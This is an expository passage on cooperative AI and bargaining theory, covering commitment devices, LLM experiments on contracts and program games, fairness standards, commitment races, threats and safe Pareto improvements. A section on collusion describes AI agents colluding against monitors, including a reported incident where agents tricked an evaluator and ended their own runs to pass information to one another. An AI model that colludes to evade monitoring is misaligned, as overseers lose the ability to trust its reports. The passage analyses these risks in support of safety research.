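The one-shot game leaves out shifts in power, when the rising side cannot credibly promise restraint. Suppose A and B divide 100 units a year for ten years. A would win a war with probability 0.6 this year, but 0.8 from next year on. The winner takes all the units from then on, and each side loses 15 units by fighting. If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 1,000 − 15 = 385 units.

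If B waits, A can demand so much next year that B gets no more than it would from a war at the new odds, which is 0.2 × 900 − 15 = 165 units over the remaining nine years. Even if A lets B have all 100 units this year, B will end up with only 265, so it attacks at once.

A binding promise of 40 units a year would prevent the war. B would get 400 in total and A would get 600, more than the 585 it would get from fighting. But next year A would still owe B 360 units and could force B to settle for 165, so A would gain 195 by breaking the promise. Clifton suggests that the rising party could instead commit not to become much more powerful, or to compensate the other side for its weaker position. Those promises are useful only if they still bind the rising party after it has grown stronger.

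Reading A's program this year gives B little protection if A can rewrite it next year. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists changes made after inspection among the difficulties with program commitments. One solution is for A to deposit more than 195 units with a third party and lose them if it breaks its promise. A would then have no reason to break its promise. The necessary deposit would shrink each year, to just over 35 units in the last year. But the third party would have to be one that A could not overpower, even when A was at its strongest.

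### Language models in program games

Until recently, almost all research on program games was theoretical. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models could predict a program's behaviour from its code. They asked the models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 per cent of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. Newer models would probably do better, but even a few misreadings could be harmful if agents used this method to check an arms agreement.

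Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped. After each match, each agent could read its opponent's program and write a new one for itself. The deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderately to agents that tried to exploit them.

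When the more successful types were allowed to spread, the outcome depended on the game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents that only maximised their score took over.

It is unclear how much the ability to read code contributed. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when they relied more on the history of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection. Each match lasted ten rounds, so those strategies could work without access to code. The experiment shows that language models can write such strategies, but it is weak evidence that they would reach a program equilibrium in a one-shot game.

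In Glass's game, each strategy is a short document written in prose instead of code. One player receives a sum of money and either splits it equally or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' documents and decides what the player with the money would do. Among nine strategies, the winner shared with any strategy that would share with it. The strategy that always kept the money came last, and the one that always shared came second to last.

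When two copies of the winning strategy met, the rule allowed both to share or both to take, and the judge chose sharing. A language model can thus handle documents that no formal proof could, but the players have to trust its interpretation. Sharing also required little sacrifice under Glass's assumptions, since receiving a share was worth about five times what the giver gave up.

### Contracts that change the payoffs

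A contract can make cooperation worthwhile without either agent reading the other's code, provided someone enforces the contract. Suppose A and B agree that whoever keeps its weapons must pay the other 1.5 units. If B dismantles, A now gets 2 by dismantling and 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 by keeping its weapons. If B keeps its weapons, A gets 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 by dismantling and 1 by keeping its own, because the two payments cancel out. Dismantling is better for A in both cases, as it would be with any payment above 1 unit.

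*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation. It tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four games, including this Prisoner's Dilemma. The models played in every combination. In the contract condition, each agent proposed a set of payments, the group voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if everyone accepted it.

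| Condition | Share of the possible gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% |
| Reputation, with new partners each round | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that acts for those who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

When Tewolde and colleagues simulated populations in which more successful models spread, repetition, mediation and contracts each brought the models close to full cooperation. Refusing the contract and defecting remained an equilibrium, but the models seldom reached it.

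Some models gained more from contracts than others. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from universal cooperation, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Claude's result varied widely between games, and Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes overly nice. An agent can evidently help create an efficient agreement and still get a poor deal for its principal.

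### When promises fall due later

In those games, the agents signed a contract and then acted at once. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, studied a game in which one agent often has to help before the other helps in return. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board of coloured tiles, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each move. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. A player who reaches the far corner gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and one who doesn't gets nothing.

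Wyse and colleagues used 80 boards. On 20 *independent* boards, both players could finish alone. On 20 *mutually dependent* boards, each player needed two chips from the other to finish. On 40 *asymmetric* boards, Red could finish alone but Blue needed Red's help. In the main version of the game, players could promise to pay for each other's later moves but could also break those promises.

The experiment compared these promises alone with three kinds of contract, which the players negotiated before their first move:

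- **Tile contracts in code** listed the tiles that each player would pay for. The game transferred the chips automatically, and a player who could not pay scored zero.
- **Points contracts in code** gave one player up to 20 of the other's points if the other finished.
- **Natural-language contracts** covered tiles too, but existed only as the text of the negotiation. A language model judged whether each move fell under the agreement.

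Six models played against copies of themselves: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama Maverick, Llama Scout and two sizes of Qwen 3. All had instructions to be selfish. *Normalized joint reward* is the two players' combined score as a fraction of the maximum of 140 points.

| Contract | Normalized joint reward | Both players finished | Both beat playing alone (asymmetric boards) | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
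| None | 0.77 | 60% | 0% | 32% |
| Tiles, in code | 0.89 | 79% | 6% | 29% |
| Points, in code | 0.78 | 62% | 10% | 30% |
| Tiles, in natural language | 0.75 | 57% | 9% | 33% |

Only the tile contracts in code clearly improved the joint reward. Under these contracts, the agents were not much more honest about the promises they still made, but they made 38 per cent fewer promises because the contract already covered some of the moves. The points contracts gave a player a reason to help without obliging it to, and raised the joint reward by only 0.01.

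The zero result for games without contracts also depends on the promises being non-binding. When players could swap chips on the spot without a contract, both beat their solo scores on 20 per cent of asymmetric boards.

**Why natural language did worse.** On mutually dependent boards, both players finished in 61 per cent of games without contracts, 79 per cent with tile contracts in code and 46 per cent with tile contracts in natural language. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 tiles per game. Since the players needed four chips from each other in total, they usually had to make further deals. They proposed 1.4 further deals per game under natural-language contracts, compared with 3.0 under contracts in code. They also cited the existing contract in 94 per cent of their refusals to trade, compared with 74 per cent under contracts in code.

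Wyse and colleagues conclude that the natural-language contract made the agents overconfident that they had secured what they needed. They found only three errors among 1,155 moves the judge had approved. That check would not reveal moves the judge had wrongly refused, so the judge may still have caused some of the failures.

**Who gained.** On asymmetric boards, tile contracts written in code raised Blue's average score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to Red's. Red had the stronger position but often failed to use it, and 49 per cent of the contracts on these boards gave both players the same number of tiles. Points contracts were often more lopsided. In one negotiation, Red demanded 20 points for one red chip and got 18. If both players could take six-move routes, Red would finish with 83 points instead of 70, and Blue with 57 instead of nothing. The agents seldom found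 deals like this that benefit both sides.

When GPT-4.1 played Red and could see Blue's position, it drove a harder bargain and secured a net 12.9 points in points contracts, compared with 5.1 when each player's position was hidden from the other. As in the earlier trading experiments, more information helped the stronger side claim a larger share.

Wyse and colleagues also ran 320 games between different models on boards where each player depended on the other. Without a contract, the smaller Qwen model kept only 6 of its 133 promises to GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0 points when it moved first. A tile contract written in code raised GPT-4.1's average to 54 and Qwen's from 8 to 47.

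Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1. The pair scored slightly higher without a tile contract, about 132 combined compared with 120. Each figure comes from only 20 games per playing order, but the pattern makes sense. Enforcement is most valuable between agents that would otherwise break their promises, and a contract that fixes the wrong moves in advance can leave agents that would have kept their promises worse off.

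All six models are now well behind the best, and stronger models might write better contracts or be better at finding loopholes in them. Most of the results come from self-play, and copies of one model share the same negotiating habits, which may make agreement easier. These results also rest on one game per board and contract type. The prompts gave each agent the best route for both players. The main limitation is that the game always enforced the contracts in code, so the experiment shows what agents do with reliable enforcement, but not how rival powers could obtain it.

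### When agents cooperate against someone else

The tools that let A and B keep a peace agreement would also let them keep a price-fixing agreement. Suppose they are two sellers, and "cooperate" means charging a high price. Each is tempted to undercut the other, so they face the same Prisoner's Dilemma, and the same programs and contracts can keep the price high. Each seller gains 1 unit when they move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. If their customers lose 3 units in total, the agreement is a Pareto improvement for the sellers but leaves sellers and customers combined 1 unit worse off.

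Agents may also collude against their own principals. Some AI control methods use one system to check another and report misbehaviour. If each agent would gain by reporting the other, but both would be better off if neither did, they again face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to those reports, agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Agents can therefore collude without a formal contract, though a binding device could make their cooperation more reliable.

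Evidence from markets supports the same conclusion. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that language-model agents tended to cooperate when a game lasted several rounds and both players could gain. It also cites studies in which interacting agents raised prices above the competitive level. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their cooperation mechanisms could support collusion.

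Duclaux and colleagues propose limiting what agents can learn about one another. In their experiments, each program received a signal that removed some of its uncertainty about which program it faced. It cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was a type it would cooperate with. When programs required 80 per cent confidence and the signal removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty, every equilibrium was mutual defection. When it removed 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50 per cent confidence, the threshold was 7 or 14 per cent, depending on whether the signal reflected the code or its behaviour.

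They also prove, more generally, that if both agents can always change what they do without changing what the other sees, reading each other's programs adds nothing, and the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. This helps when two agents are supposed to report each other, but in A and B's weapons agreement it means that both keep their weapons. Secrecy therefore makes sense between agents that check each other's work for the same principal, but it would be harmful between agents that need to prove their peaceful intentions to a rival.

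A program that cooperates only with identical code is well suited to a cartel because it recognises copies of itself and excludes all other programs. Many companies may use copies of the same model, which would make such recognition easier. Glass's tournament banned secret handshakes, in which strategies recognise each other by keywords or other signals unrelated to their behaviour. Such a ban still allows open conditional cooperation, but enforcing it requires an inspector who can detect the signals.

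Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that regulators and security teams can inspect agents' strategies if the agents have to submit them as code. Contracts written in code can be inspected too. Principals could require their agents to use only approved kinds of contract and to get the principals' consent before signing. That would help against agents that collude at their principals' expense, but it wouldn't protect customers if two sellers both approve of fixing prices. Outsiders such as these customers would also need a regulator with access to the contracts.

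## Incompatible demands and rival standards of fairness

Agents that can prove anything and promise anything still have to choose among the many splits that their promises could support. Suppose A and B know each other's costs and strength exactly, and each can bind itself to a demand that nothing will later change. Each locks in a demand for 60 or 40 of the 100 units before it sees the other's demand. If the demands add up to more than 100, the two sides fight and destroy everything. The table lists A's payoff first:

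| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

If A thinks B will demand 40 with probability p, demanding 60 is worth 60p on average, while demanding 40 is worth 40 for certain. A should therefore demand 60 whenever p is above 2/3, and the same goes for B. If each puts p at 70 per cent, both demand 60 and a fight is certain, although each thought it only 30 per cent likely. They can still fight even if their beliefs are accurate, since in one equilibrium each side demands 40 two times out of three and they fight one time in nine.

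In the weapons game, by contrast, A and B could agree to aim for mutual disarmament and only needed a way to bind themselves to it. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, calls such cases problems posed by nature, which growing capabilities should help to solve. Choosing between 60–40 and 40–60 is a problem posed by the other agent, with no obvious guarantee that greater capabilities will solve it. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because more kinds of agents will accept a moderate demand than an extreme one, but disagrees with people who treat this as nearly certain.

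### Commitment races

If B could see A's demand for 60 before choosing its own, B would do best to take 40. They wouldn't fight, but A would get 20 units more than B just for committing first. The standard illustration of this advantage is a driver in Chicken who wins by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how the advantage could push agents to bind themselves as early as possible, before they have thought carefully about what to demand.

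Whether an agent commits "first" here depends on what it knows when it decides, not on clock time. Suppose A locks in a demand for 60 at noon, and B can inspect it an hour later. B may refuse to look, as Alice and Bob could, or may have bound itself that morning to demand 60 whatever it sees. A's commitment then has no influence on B, and they fight. When agents can see each other's commitments, they therefore compete over the rules for responding to demands rather than over the demands themselves. Some decision theorists recommend *updateless* agents, which follow the policy they would have chosen before learning anything. DiGiovanni points out that if two such agents both ignore information that would weaken their bargaining position, they are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken.

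Committing early helps only if it changes what the other side does. Suppose B demands 40 with probability 0.7 and 60 otherwise, regardless of what A does. If A commits to 60 before seeing B's demand, it gets 42 on average. If A waits to see the demand, it can take 60 when B has asked for 40, and 40 when B has asked for 60, which averages 54. Waiting becomes the worse choice only if B notices that A is waiting and demands 60 every time, leaving A with 40.

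More transparency can help or hurt. Clifton notes in the 2020 agenda that a country under close observation would struggle to build a doomsday device in secret. He also notes that a driver has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if nobody can see it. Even a short delay in verification may be enough to cause a disaster. In the *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, and discover that these demands are incompatible only when they check each other's work.

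One reason for doubt is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo replies that people can't simply choose to be committed to revenge for life, whereas an AI might only have to change its code. Another objection is that an AI that commits before thinking would make too many other mistakes to ever become dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not rely on it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligence could escape the race by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between demands from leading to disaster.

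### Several fair answers

An obvious remedy is for both agents to demand only what is fair. This is easy in the 60–40 game, because A and B are in identical positions and can toss a coin for the larger share, but it is much harder when their positions differ.

Suppose they have to divide 100 hours of computing time. Each hour is worth 1 unit to A and half a unit to B, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If u₁ and u₂ are the values they receive, the efficient divisions satisfy

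u₁/100 + u₂/50 = 1.

Economists have proposed several impartial standards for choosing among these divisions:

| Standard | Hours for A | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash: the highest product of the two gains | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky: each gets the same fraction of its best possible gain | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Egalitarian: equal gains | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Utilitarian: the highest total | 100 | 100 | 0 |

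If A insists on the Nash solution and B on equal gains, A demands 50 hours and B demands 66.7. Each demand follows a respectable principle, but together they exceed the available time by 16.7 hours.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions agree here only because the frontier is a straight line. If A can use no more than 60 hours, the Nash solution still gives A 50 hours, because it doesn't depend on options that neither side would have chosen. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A only 37.5 hours, because A's best possible gain has shrunk. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies, one defining bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution and the other as demanding more than Kalai–Smorodinsky. In this scenario, they meet years later and end up in all-out war.

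The egalitarian and utilitarian standards also require a common scale for A's and B's gains. If someone recorded B's values in units half as large, every number in B's column would double, and "equal gains" would mean 50 hours each. The other two standards don't depend on the scale, but principals may reasonably disagree about whether that is desirable.

Fairness can still rule out some demands. Suppose there are only two efficient outcomes, one worth 15 to A and 10 to B, and the other worth 1 to A and 11 to B. No impartial standard would justify choosing the second.

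### Agents trained on different standards

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when principals train their agents separately. It compared games that have one obvious cooperative outcome, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with games that have several. It measured how well agents played with their training partners and then with agents from other training runs.

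One of their learning methods, a version of tit-for-tat, trains an agent to maximise a chosen standard of joint welfare and to punish a partner that departs from it. The other, called LOLA, has no explicit standard but accounts for how an agent's changes will affect its opponent's learning. Both methods usually cooperated with unfamiliar partners when there was one obvious way to do so. In games with several cooperative outcomes, they did slightly worse with unfamiliar partners that followed the same standard, and much worse when the standards differed.

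In the most informative game, a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. They can collect shared coins only by stepping on them together, and each can collect other coins only in its own colour. The players earn the highest total reward by always collecting shared coins, but one then gets more than the other. The split is more equal if the player who gets less sometimes collects a coin of its own colour.

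Some tit-for-tat agents had learned to maximise the total reward, and others the total minus a penalty for inequality. Stastny and colleagues also built agents that could switch between the two standards. In the table, 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the standards and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate:

| First player's standard | Second player: total reward | Second player: less inequality | Second player: either |
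|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same pair of standards scored 0.12 with one assignment to the players and 0.92 when the players swapped standards, probably because different standards do little harm when each player's standard favours its partner. If A insisted on equal gains and B on the Nash solution, their claims would add up to only 83.3 of the 100 hours, so they would be compatible. When the standards did clash, agents sometimes mistook a partner's adherence to its own standard for cheating and punished the partner.

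This is early evidence from small networks in simple games. The agents knew each other's rewards exactly, which rules out private information as an explanation but is unrealistic. In one of the other games, Stastny and colleagues discarded runs in which an agent trained on total reward had learned the more equal outcome. The disagreements in that game may therefore have been sharper than training alone would produce.

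Later work examined how agents come to follow a norm. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) studied agents that judge one another by how they treat third parties. Some norms that were stable in theory failed in practice because learning agents never found the strategies that would sustain them. Stern judging, a strict norm under which agents approve of helping those in good standing and of refusing to help everyone else, worked almost as well in practice as in theory.

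A language model's norms can also depend on its prompt. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites research by Bhattacharya and colleagues, who found that models' fairness in bargaining comes from their initial training and carries no explicit guarantee. It also cites Mouri Zadeh Khaki and Choi, who found that models violated fairness more often when prompts pushed them aggressively to maximise their reward. Two companies could therefore deploy the same model with different prompts and get agents with different standards of fairness.

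### Agents that can switch standards

Stastny and colleagues call an agent *norm-adaptive* if it can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their agent starts with one standard from an approved list. If its partner seems to be following another standard, it picks again from the list, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of the standards on it. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, the score rose to 0.69 when the second player was made adaptive and to 0.91 when the first player was. Coordination failed only when the two players' lists shared no standard.

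A flexible agent is easy to exploit, however. Suppose A's and B's agents can each be flexible, or can insist on the standard that favours their own principal. If two flexible agents choose between equal hours and equal gains by tossing a coin, the average values are:

| | B is flexible | B insists on equal gains |
|---|---|---|
| **A is flexible** | 41.7, 29.2 | 33.3, 33.3 |
| **A insists on equal hours** | 50, 25 | 0, 0 |

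The designers are back in their contest over whose agent will be more stubborn, which here takes the form of Chicken.

Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off is unavoidable. If B's agent can't be exploited, A can't get more from it than B's standard allows, which is 33.3. If A's agent can't be exploited either, B gets at most 25. Two such agents can therefore do no better than 33.3 for A and 25 for B, which leaves a sixth of the computing time unused. Any agent that regularly does better against rival standards must give someone an incentive to exploit it.

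### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed a rule that comes close to this limit. An agent may accept less than it considers fair, but only if the other side also gets less than the agent considers fair for that side. For example, A could settle for 33 units as long as B got slightly less than 25. B then gains nothing by adopting a more self-serving idea of fairness. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalised the idea by giving each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited.

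Armstrong suggested in the comments that each side should get what the other considers fair for it, which gives the 33.3 and 25 above. But A could then reduce B's share, or threaten to, without losing anything itself, and even slight spite would give A a reason to reduce it. Yudkowsky's small penalty removes that incentive.

A later version of the rule uses chance. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Yudkowsky, in *Ultimatum Game* (2016), suggests accepting an unfair offer just often enough that the proposer would have done slightly better by being fair. If $5 is fair and the offer is q dollars, the responder accepts with probability

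(5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

The next table compares this rule with the behaviour of people in an experiment that Yudkowsky cites:

| Offer | People accept | Proposer's average | The rule accepts | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 100% | $5.00 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 83% | $4.99 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 71% | $4.98 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 62% | $4.98 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 55% | $4.97 |

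People punish low offers much more severely than the rule requires. This might make sense if some responders are too lenient. Suppose most responders accept $3 70 per cent of the time, but a few accept it 90 per cent of the time. If more than one responder in 14 is that lenient, offering $3 earns more on average than offering $5, and the others have to reject it more often to discourage it.

In *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)*, Samin (2024) extends the rule to Chicken. In one example, a fair outcome is worth 2 to each driver, a driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other gives way, and each loses 100 in a crash. If the other driver gives way 97 per cent of the time, the aggressive driver averages 1.85, which is less than the 2 from the fair outcome.

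The rule leads to very few fights when a fight would be ruinous, but to many more when the aggressor has little to lose. In the original dispute over 100 units, a fight was worth 45 to A. If 60 is fair and A demands 74, B must refuse, and so fight, more than 14/29, or 48 per cent, of the time to make the demand unprofitable. B also needs to know A's payoffs to calculate this probability. If B knows nothing about them, Samin recommends never giving in.

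Other weaknesses appeared in the discussion of Samin's post. A proposer who can make a second offer might first ask for a 9–1 split, which the rule accepts about half the time, and then offer 5–5 if the responder refuses. This earns the proposer about $7 on average. Samin suggests rejecting all early offers and applying the rule only to the last one. But a proposer may have a legitimate reason to return with a better offer, such as new information about what the goods are worth, and the responder can't always tell whether the proposer has such a reason.

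A commenter raised the more basic objection that the rule discourages aggression only if the aggressor takes the target's policy into account, and the aggressor has the same reason as the target to ignore the other side's policy. If A's designer never looks at B's rule and builds an agent that always demands $9, that agent will earn less than $5 on average. That is a reason not to build it, but once built, it will clash with B 45 per cent of the time. Graded refusal works well between agents that honestly disagree about fairness and against aggressors that look ahead, but it protects much less against an aggressor that has already committed itself.

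### Fallbacks for clashing demands

Agents can also agree in advance on what to do if their demands conflict. Clifton suggests a hierarchy of conditional commitments, in which incompatible commitments at one level trigger a bargaining process at the next. For example, if A and B each demand 60 out of 100 and their fallback is to split the excess of 20 equally, each gives up 10 and they settle at 50–50.

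This fallback rewards larger demands. If A demands 80 instead, the excess is 40, each side gives up 20, and A ends up with 60. A gains half a unit for every extra unit it demands. A safer fallback gives each side only what the other's demand leaves over. Two demands for 60 then produce 40 each, with 20 units wasted, and A gains nothing by asking for more. But this is Armstrong's proposal again, so it also lets A hurt B without losing anything itself.

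A and B may also disagree about the fallback, since each can commit to a different second-level procedure. Clifton's 2020 agenda describes a similar problem with "careful commitments", where each side promises to carry out a threat only if the other rejects a specified split. The method fails if the two sides calculate that split using different bargaining solutions or slightly different payoff estimates. Adding levels helps if agents agree on procedures more readily than on outcomes, which is plausible but unproven.

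Even a good fallback can change what the parties demand before they resort to it. DiGiovanni imagines an aligned AI, Friendly, and a misaligned one, Clippy, considering Yudkowsky's 2013 procedure. Clippy fears that Friendly will demand more once the procedure rules out the worst kind of conflict, so it refuses to take part. Friendly could promise not to raise its demands, but Clippy would need to verify what Friendly would have demanded without the procedure. Safe Pareto improvements, which aim to make clashes less harmful without changing the demands, face the same problem.

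### Instructions to be cautious

Developers could also tell AI systems to be careful about making binding commitments. Clifton proposes an "overseer's manual" on which kinds of reasoning about commitments people should encourage or discourage in their AI. The manual would need to prevent catastrophic commitments until someone had thought the problem through, but it would not need to solve bargaining theory. DiGiovanni suggests a minimal version that tells an aligned AI to be cautious when it thinks it has to decide about a commitment without consulting people. DiGiovanni doubts that all of this can be left to later AIs, because people might lock in bad decisions before those AIs can advise them.

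A cautious system can also be exploited if it waits and then accepts the best available deal. In the 60–40 game, a rival that knows A will wait can leave it with 40. If the rival can demand any amount, it will ask for 99. The instructions therefore have to include some policy for refusing bad offers, such as graded refusal, and that policy is itself a commitment. They can still safely forbid irrevocable demands that make no allowance for a rival with a different idea of fairness.

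In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. DiGiovanni expects that unambiguous failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and it is unclear how well the results will apply to future systems.

### How greater credibility can increase losses

Threats have much the same structure as other bargaining. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that the two sides are in effect negotiating what the threatener will get for not carrying out the threat. Suppose a threatener demands 5 units from a target. If the threat is carried out, the threatener loses 2 units and the target loses either 20 or 6, with equal probability. Only the target knows which. The threatener can try to commit itself to carrying out the threat, and both sides know the probability that this will work. If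 it fails and the target refuses the demand, nothing happens.

The target pays if the expected harm from refusing is more than 5:

| Chance that the threat is binding | Who pays | Threatener's average | Target's average | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Nobody, so there is no threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | Only the target that would lose 20 | 2.1 | −3.7 | 1.6 |
| 80% | Only the target that would lose 20 | 1.7 | −4.9 | 3.2 |
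| 100% | Both kinds of target | 5 | −5 | 0 |

At 20 per cent, even the more vulnerable target would refuse, so threatening is pointless. At 40 per cent, the vulnerable target gives in and threats become profitable, but the other target still refuses, and the threat against it is sometimes carried out. Raising the figure from 40 to 80 per cent changes neither target's behaviour, and the threatener simply carries out twice as many of its threats. At 100 per cent, the losses from carried-out threats disappear because both targets give in, though this outcome is very bad for them.

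Even this peace depends on the targets not making commitments of their own. Suppose one target in five has bound itself never to pay, and the threatener can't see this before committing. With perfectly credible threats, the average loss is then 0.2 × (13 + 2) = 3 units, almost as much as at 80 per cent. Perfect credibility removes doubt about whether each side will keep its commitments, but it also means that incompatible commitments always end in harm.

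Technology that makes only agreements more credible would avoid much of this danger. Human law already makes a similar distinction. Courts enforce many contracts but, as Clifton notes, the law typically doesn't let people who make threats ask to be locked up if they fail to carry them out. A general-purpose commitment device for AI agents would have no such restriction unless its designers added one. To do that, they would need a way to distinguish a threat from a firm refusal to accept a bad deal.

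## Safe Pareto improvements: making failed bargaining less costly

Splitting the excess between clashing demands makes a clash less harmful, but it also rewards larger demands. A *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) aims to reduce the harm without rewarding larger demands. It is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. If p stands for the strategies they would have used and f(p) for the changed ones, then f is an SPI if every agent does at least as well under f(p) as under p, whatever p is, and someone does better for at least one p. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to Oesterheld's unpublished 2016 work on surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something the target does not really care about.

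Suppose A and B agree that if they can't settle their dispute over 100 units, they will simulate the war instead of fighting it and give everything to the simulated winner. The simulation destroys nothing, so failing to settle is now worth 60 to A and 40 to B, instead of 45 and 25. But the agreement can still leave A worse off. If A demands 70, B would have accepted the remaining 30 to avoid a real war, but will now refuse because the simulation is worth 40. A then gets 60 on average instead of 70. To make the simulation safe for A, B must also commit to give way whenever it would have done so to avoid a real war. DiGiovanni describes the general approach as reducing the damage from conflict but bargaining as if the damage were unchanged. He lists as historical precedents single combat and "counting coup", in which warriors won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him.

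If both sides keep to this, they don't need to agree on what is fair or on how the bargaining would have gone. If they would have settled on 70–30, they still do, and if they would have fought, both do better on average.

An ordinary agreement does depend on such predictions. In one version of Chicken, if one driver dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the one who swerves gets 1. Both get 3 if both swerve, and −9 if both dare and crash. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 3 on average. But if each is confident that the other will swerve, each expects 5 and rejects the coin toss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that drivers may misstate what they expect. A driver who fears a crash still has reason to claim that the other will swerve.

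### Instructions to delegates

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) formalizes the idea. In its model, each player sends a representative to play a game on its behalf. By default, the representatives play the original game as well as they can. The players can instead jointly tell them to consider only some of the actions and to value the outcomes differently than the players do.

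Suppose A and B play Chicken over a border post, and each can send its representative with or without an army. If both come armed, the payoffs are those above. If neither does, the payoffs are the same except that a clash leaves each side with −2 instead of −9. If only one side comes armed, that side gets 6 and the other gets −10. Coming armed is better for each side whatever the other does, so by default both come armed.

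The players now tell their representatives to come unarmed but to treat a clash as if it were still worth −9. The representatives face the same choice between daring and swerving, with the same apparent payoffs, so they do whatever they would have done with armies. If they clash, it harms the players much less.

This reasoning needs two assumptions about the representatives:

1. They never choose a *strictly dominated* action, meaning one that does worse than some other action whatever the other side does. Removing such actions therefore doesn't change how they play.
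2. They play *isomorphic* games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if relabelling the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other. Rescaling means multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

Neither assumption specifies who will dare and who will swerve, so the players don't need to estimate how likely each outcome is. But the second assumption is questionable for current language models, because those tested by Jensen and colleagues often changed their answers when the options were reordered. A model that reacts to such details may also dare more readily when its instructions don't mention an army.

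The players must also be able to trust each other's instructions. If A's representative secretly uses the true value of −2 for a clash, it has less reason to swerve than B's representative, which still treats a clash as −9.

### Token games

Sauerberg and Oesterheld replace the special instructions with a *token game*. Each player privately writes down a move, and they reveal their moves at the same time. The moves matter only because the players have committed in advance to particular real actions and payments for each combination. Each side can then check whether the other has done what it promised, without knowing how the other's representative values outcomes.

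Their main example adds a third action to Chicken. B can now concede, which gives A 8 and B nothing whatever A does. B always does better by swerving, so conceding is strictly dominated and B would never choose it in the original game. The token game makes use of it anyway:

| Moves | Original payoffs (A, B) | Token-game payoffs (A, B) | What the players commit to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
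| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B concedes and A pays B 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B concedes and A pays B 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B concedes and A pays B 4 |

Every payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5. No outcome is worse for either player, and most are better.

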